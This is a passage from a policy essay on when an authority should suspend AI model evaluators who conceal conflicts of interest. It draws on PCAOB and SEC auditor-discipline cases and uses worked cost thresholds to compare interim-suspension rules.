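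By late February Chen and the SEC's lawyers had agreed that the SEC could decide the case on written documents alone. The last filing was in May 2023, but as of June 2026 the SEC listed no final decision. The SEC's *Rules Relating to Temporary Orders and Suspensions* require hearings and decisions in such cases "at the earliest possible time". Chen's accounting licence was inactive, so the wait may not have harmed him much, but a similar wait could end a working evaluator's career.

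Under the statute in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7215*, the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, normally has to bring specific charges against an auditor and hear the auditor's response before it can impose a penalty. It can then suspend an auditor only for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or for repeated negligence, though it can also suspend one who refuses to cooperate with an investigation. An appeal to the SEC automatically puts the penalty on hold unless the SEC orders otherwise, and the PCAOB can't report the penalty to the public while it is on hold.

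Auditors can exploit slow disciplinary proceedings. Before a PCAOB inspection in October 2008, people at the accounting firm Kabani & Company added to, altered and backdated the files of three audits. The PCAOB learned of this only after a reviewer left the firm in 2009 and reported it. A hearing officer ruled against the firm in April 2014, and the board confirmed the ruling in January 2015, but the firm appealed.

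In its *Motion for and Brief in Support of Termination of the Stay* (2015), the PCAOB complained that the firm had issued at least eight more audit reports, for seven public companies, since the hearing officer's ruling. The SEC upheld the penalties in March 2017 and called the firm's conduct an "egregious attempt to deceive the PCAOB". The penalties took effect on 10 March (PCAOB, 2017), more than eight years after the inspection.

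Neither Chen nor Kabani was accused of hiding a conflict of interest. A closer case is one of the SEC's first enforcement actions over auditors' close personal relationships with clients, described in its *Ernst & Young, Former Partners Charged With Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2016). An auditor had a romantic relationship with a finance executive while she worked on the audit of his company. The relationship lasted from March 2012 to June 2014, according to City AM's *EY pays $9.3m to settle charges that former auditors got ‘too close’*. Ernst & Young settled the charges in September 2016, more than two years after the relationship ended.

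Ernst & Young was partly at fault in the case that led the SEC to fine it over close relationships with clients. Fox Business' *SEC Fines Ernst & Young In First Case Over 'close' Relationships* (2016) reported that the firm's independence procedures included no specific question about close personal relationships with clients. Before suspending an evaluator for leaving out a relationship, an authority should check that its own form had a question about relationships.

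Cases about simple disclosure failures can move much faster. In December 2025 the PCAOB (2025) sanctioned the audit firm Beckles & Co. for the late filing of forms that show who worked on nine public company audits. The firm had filed them only in late August, after PCAOB staff contacted it. The PCAOB did not need to argue at length about the firm's intent, because the firm agreed to settle and anyone can check whether a form was late.

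In the US, accredited representatives, non-lawyers who help immigrants with their cases, face a slower version of interim suspension. The regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile requires government lawyers to send a petition to the representative, who then has 30 days to reply. That would be too slow for an AI test that lasts ten days, so a procedure for evaluators would have to fit the length of the work.

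### When is immediate suspension worth it?

Before a hearing, an authority can make two mistakes. It can leave a compromised evaluator in place or suspend one who should have stayed. Let p be the chance that there is a hidden tie that matters, H the harm of leaving the evaluator in place until the hearing, and D the cost of a wrong suspension. Suspending at once is the better choice if:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

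This is the same as saying that p must be greater than D ÷ (H + D).

The numbers below are invented. Each day that a compromised evaluator stays costs $40,000, mostly because someone has to repeat the work. A wrong suspension costs $60,000 in lost clients and reputation, however short it is, plus $4,000 a day for a replacement. If there is no replacement, the daily cost is $120,000, because the release has to wait or important tests don't happen.

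| Days until the hearing | H | D with a replacement | Suspend if p is above | D without a replacement | Suspend if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80,000 | $68,000 | 46% | $300,000 | 79% |
| 10 | $400,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $1,260,000 | 76% |
| 30 | $1,200,000 | $180,000 | 13% | $3,660,000 | 75% |

When the hearing is ten days away and a replacement is available, the authority should suspend the evaluator if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the undisclosed tie matters. If nobody can replace her, it should suspend her only if it thinks the chance is at least 76%. Whether a replacement is available matters much more than the exact date of the hearing.

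The table also implies that, when a replacement is available, a slower hearing justifies suspending people on weaker evidence. An authority that takes a month to hold a hearing could suspend someone on a tip with a 15% chance of being right, but should not if it can hold the hearing within ten days. The law should set the deadline for hearings so that authorities can't use their own slowness to justify suspensions.

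In deciding whether to end the automatic hold on a PCAOB penalty, the SEC similarly considers the auditor's chance of winning the appeal, irreparable injury to the auditor, harm to the public and the public interest. It doesn't put numbers on these factors, and an AI authority probably shouldn't either, because H is largely guesswork. H might be a hundred times larger than in the table if a lenient report could let a dangerous model onto the market, and an official who wants to suspend someone can always imagine such a report.

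Authorities can do more about D. They could keep a list of people ready to step in, and pay suspended evaluators their normal fee if the hearing clears them. *Gilbert v. Homar* shows that the US Constitution doesn't require suspension with pay, but back pay is an inexpensive way to reduce the harm of a mistaken suspension. Kalkar and colleagues propose designating evaluators for defined categories of work. An authority could also suspend them by category, so that someone suspended from biology testing over undisclosed shares in one developer could still evaluate AI tutors made by another company.

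A partial measure is often better than doing nothing or suspending the evaluator completely. For example, the authority could close Elena's access to the unreleased model and give her colleagues the final say on the findings, while she continues with background work. Suppose this prevents 80% of the harm from a real conflict and causes only 10% of the cost of a wrong suspension. If p is 50%, the hearing is in ten days and nobody can replace her, the expected loss is $103,000, compared with $200,000 if the authority does nothing and $630,000 if it suspends her completely.

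### Why automatic disqualification encourages hiding

Most evaluators will declare their ties because the rules require it. But a rule that makes honesty expensive will tempt some of them. An evaluator who cares only about money gains by declaring a tie if:

C < q × F

Here C is what she loses by declaring the tie, q is the chance of being caught if she hides it, and F is the penalty for hiding it.

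Suppose an assignment is worth $30,000 to an evaluator. If she hides a tie, there is a 10% chance that the authority will discover it and suspend her for a year, which would cost her $100,000, so hiding it has an expected cost of $10,000. She is better off declaring the tie if that only means handing one task to a colleague and losing $3,000, but better off hiding it if every declared tie leads to disqualification, which would cost her the full $30,000.

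The authority could fix this by raising the penalty above $300,000 or the chance of detection above 30%. An evaluator can't lose more than her career and savings, so random checks of share registers and employment records are probably a better use of the authority's money.

The bans in Illinois and California have this weakness. They apply even to ties that an auditor discloses, and neither law requires random checks. Bans can still be right for serious ties, and they may discourage people from buying shares, as disclosure discouraged conflicts in the dot experiments. But a ban needs more checking than a rule that usually lets people declare a tie and keep working.

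The same calculation applies to honest people who discover a mistake. Three months into a project, an evaluator might remember a consulting contract she forgot to declare. If correcting her declaration triggers an automatic suspension that costs her $25,000, she has a financial reason to stay quiet, which would turn an innocent mistake into deliberate concealment. If the correction takes only an hour of paperwork, she will almost certainly send it.

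### Designs compared

The strictest rule would suspend an evaluator automatically for any undeclared tie. At the other extreme, the authority would always hold a hearing first. A compromise would allow immediate suspension only when documents show wilful concealment. The table shows how each rule would handle four situations.

| Situation | Automatic suspension for any omission | Hearing always first | Immediate suspension only for documented, wilful concealment |
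|---|---|---|---|
| She forgot $300 of the developer's shares in an old pension | Suspended | Works until a hearing that is hardly worth holding | Corrects the form and continues |
| She denied being in job talks, but emails with the developer prove it | Suspended | Works on, perhaps until the test is over | Suspended, with a prompt hearing |
| The developer alleges a friendship with a competitor but has no evidence | Suspended if the allegation is enough | Works until the hearing | Works while the authority makes enquiries |
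| She reports a forgotten contract without being asked | Suspended | Works until the hearing | Authority records it and decides whether she should step aside |

The compromise gives sensible results in all four cases, but it depends on the authority recognising wilful concealment before a hearing. A short correction period would help. The authority would tell the evaluator which fact seems to be missing, close her access to sensitive systems and give her two business days to correct her disclosure or dispute the omission. A second false answer would be strong evidence that the first was deliberate. If emails already prove that she lied, the authority can skip the correction period where the law allows.

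A dishonest evaluator will use the two days to call the omission an oversight, so the authority should consider how easy the tie was to forget. A job interview last week is much harder to forget than an old client. The authority should also count repeated oversights, since the PCAOB treats repeated negligence as grounds for suspension.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar scale of responses to faults in evaluators' work. Evaluators would get a deadline to correct minor problems, while unsupported conclusions would lead to a new analysis or extra testing at the evaluator's expense.

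After an immediate suspension, the authority could have ten business days to hold the hearing and decide. If it misses the deadline, the suspension should lapse, because Chen's case suggests that an instruction to act as early as possible does little on its own. Extra time that the evaluator requests shouldn't count toward the ten days, or she could end her suspension by asking for delays. If the suspension lapses, the authority could still publish the documented tie so that readers could discount the work.

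There is also a case for making suspension compulsory once the authority has clear proof, because enforcement can change quickly with the people in charge. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, the PCAOB finalised 28 auditing actions in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year under an acting chair. Other things may explain part of the drop, but an evaluator's chance of suspension shouldn't depend heavily on who runs the office.

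The authority should normally suspend the person who hid the tie and let her firm continue the work with someone else. Similarly, under American audit law, a supervisor is not at fault for a colleague's violation if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to catch it and the supervisor followed them without cause for suspicion. A firm that knew about the tie, or never asked, has a much weaker case for continuing.

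Developers should face consequences too, since a developer usually knows whom it has paid or offered a job. A developer that knew about a tie the evaluator should have declared, and didn't report it, could be required to pay for repeating the test. This would give developers a reason to report evaluators who are too friendly to them.

Suspending an evaluator does nothing about the reports she has already finished. After finding that she hid a tie to a developer, the authority should list every report she worked on while the tie existed, mark each one as under review, and ask someone else to repeat the parts that relied on her judgement. Reports on that developer should come first, followed by reports on its competitors, which she may have judged too harshly. If the second evaluator reaches the same result, the authority should publish that as prominently as it announced the review, because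 the developer may not have known about the tie and its model may be safe.
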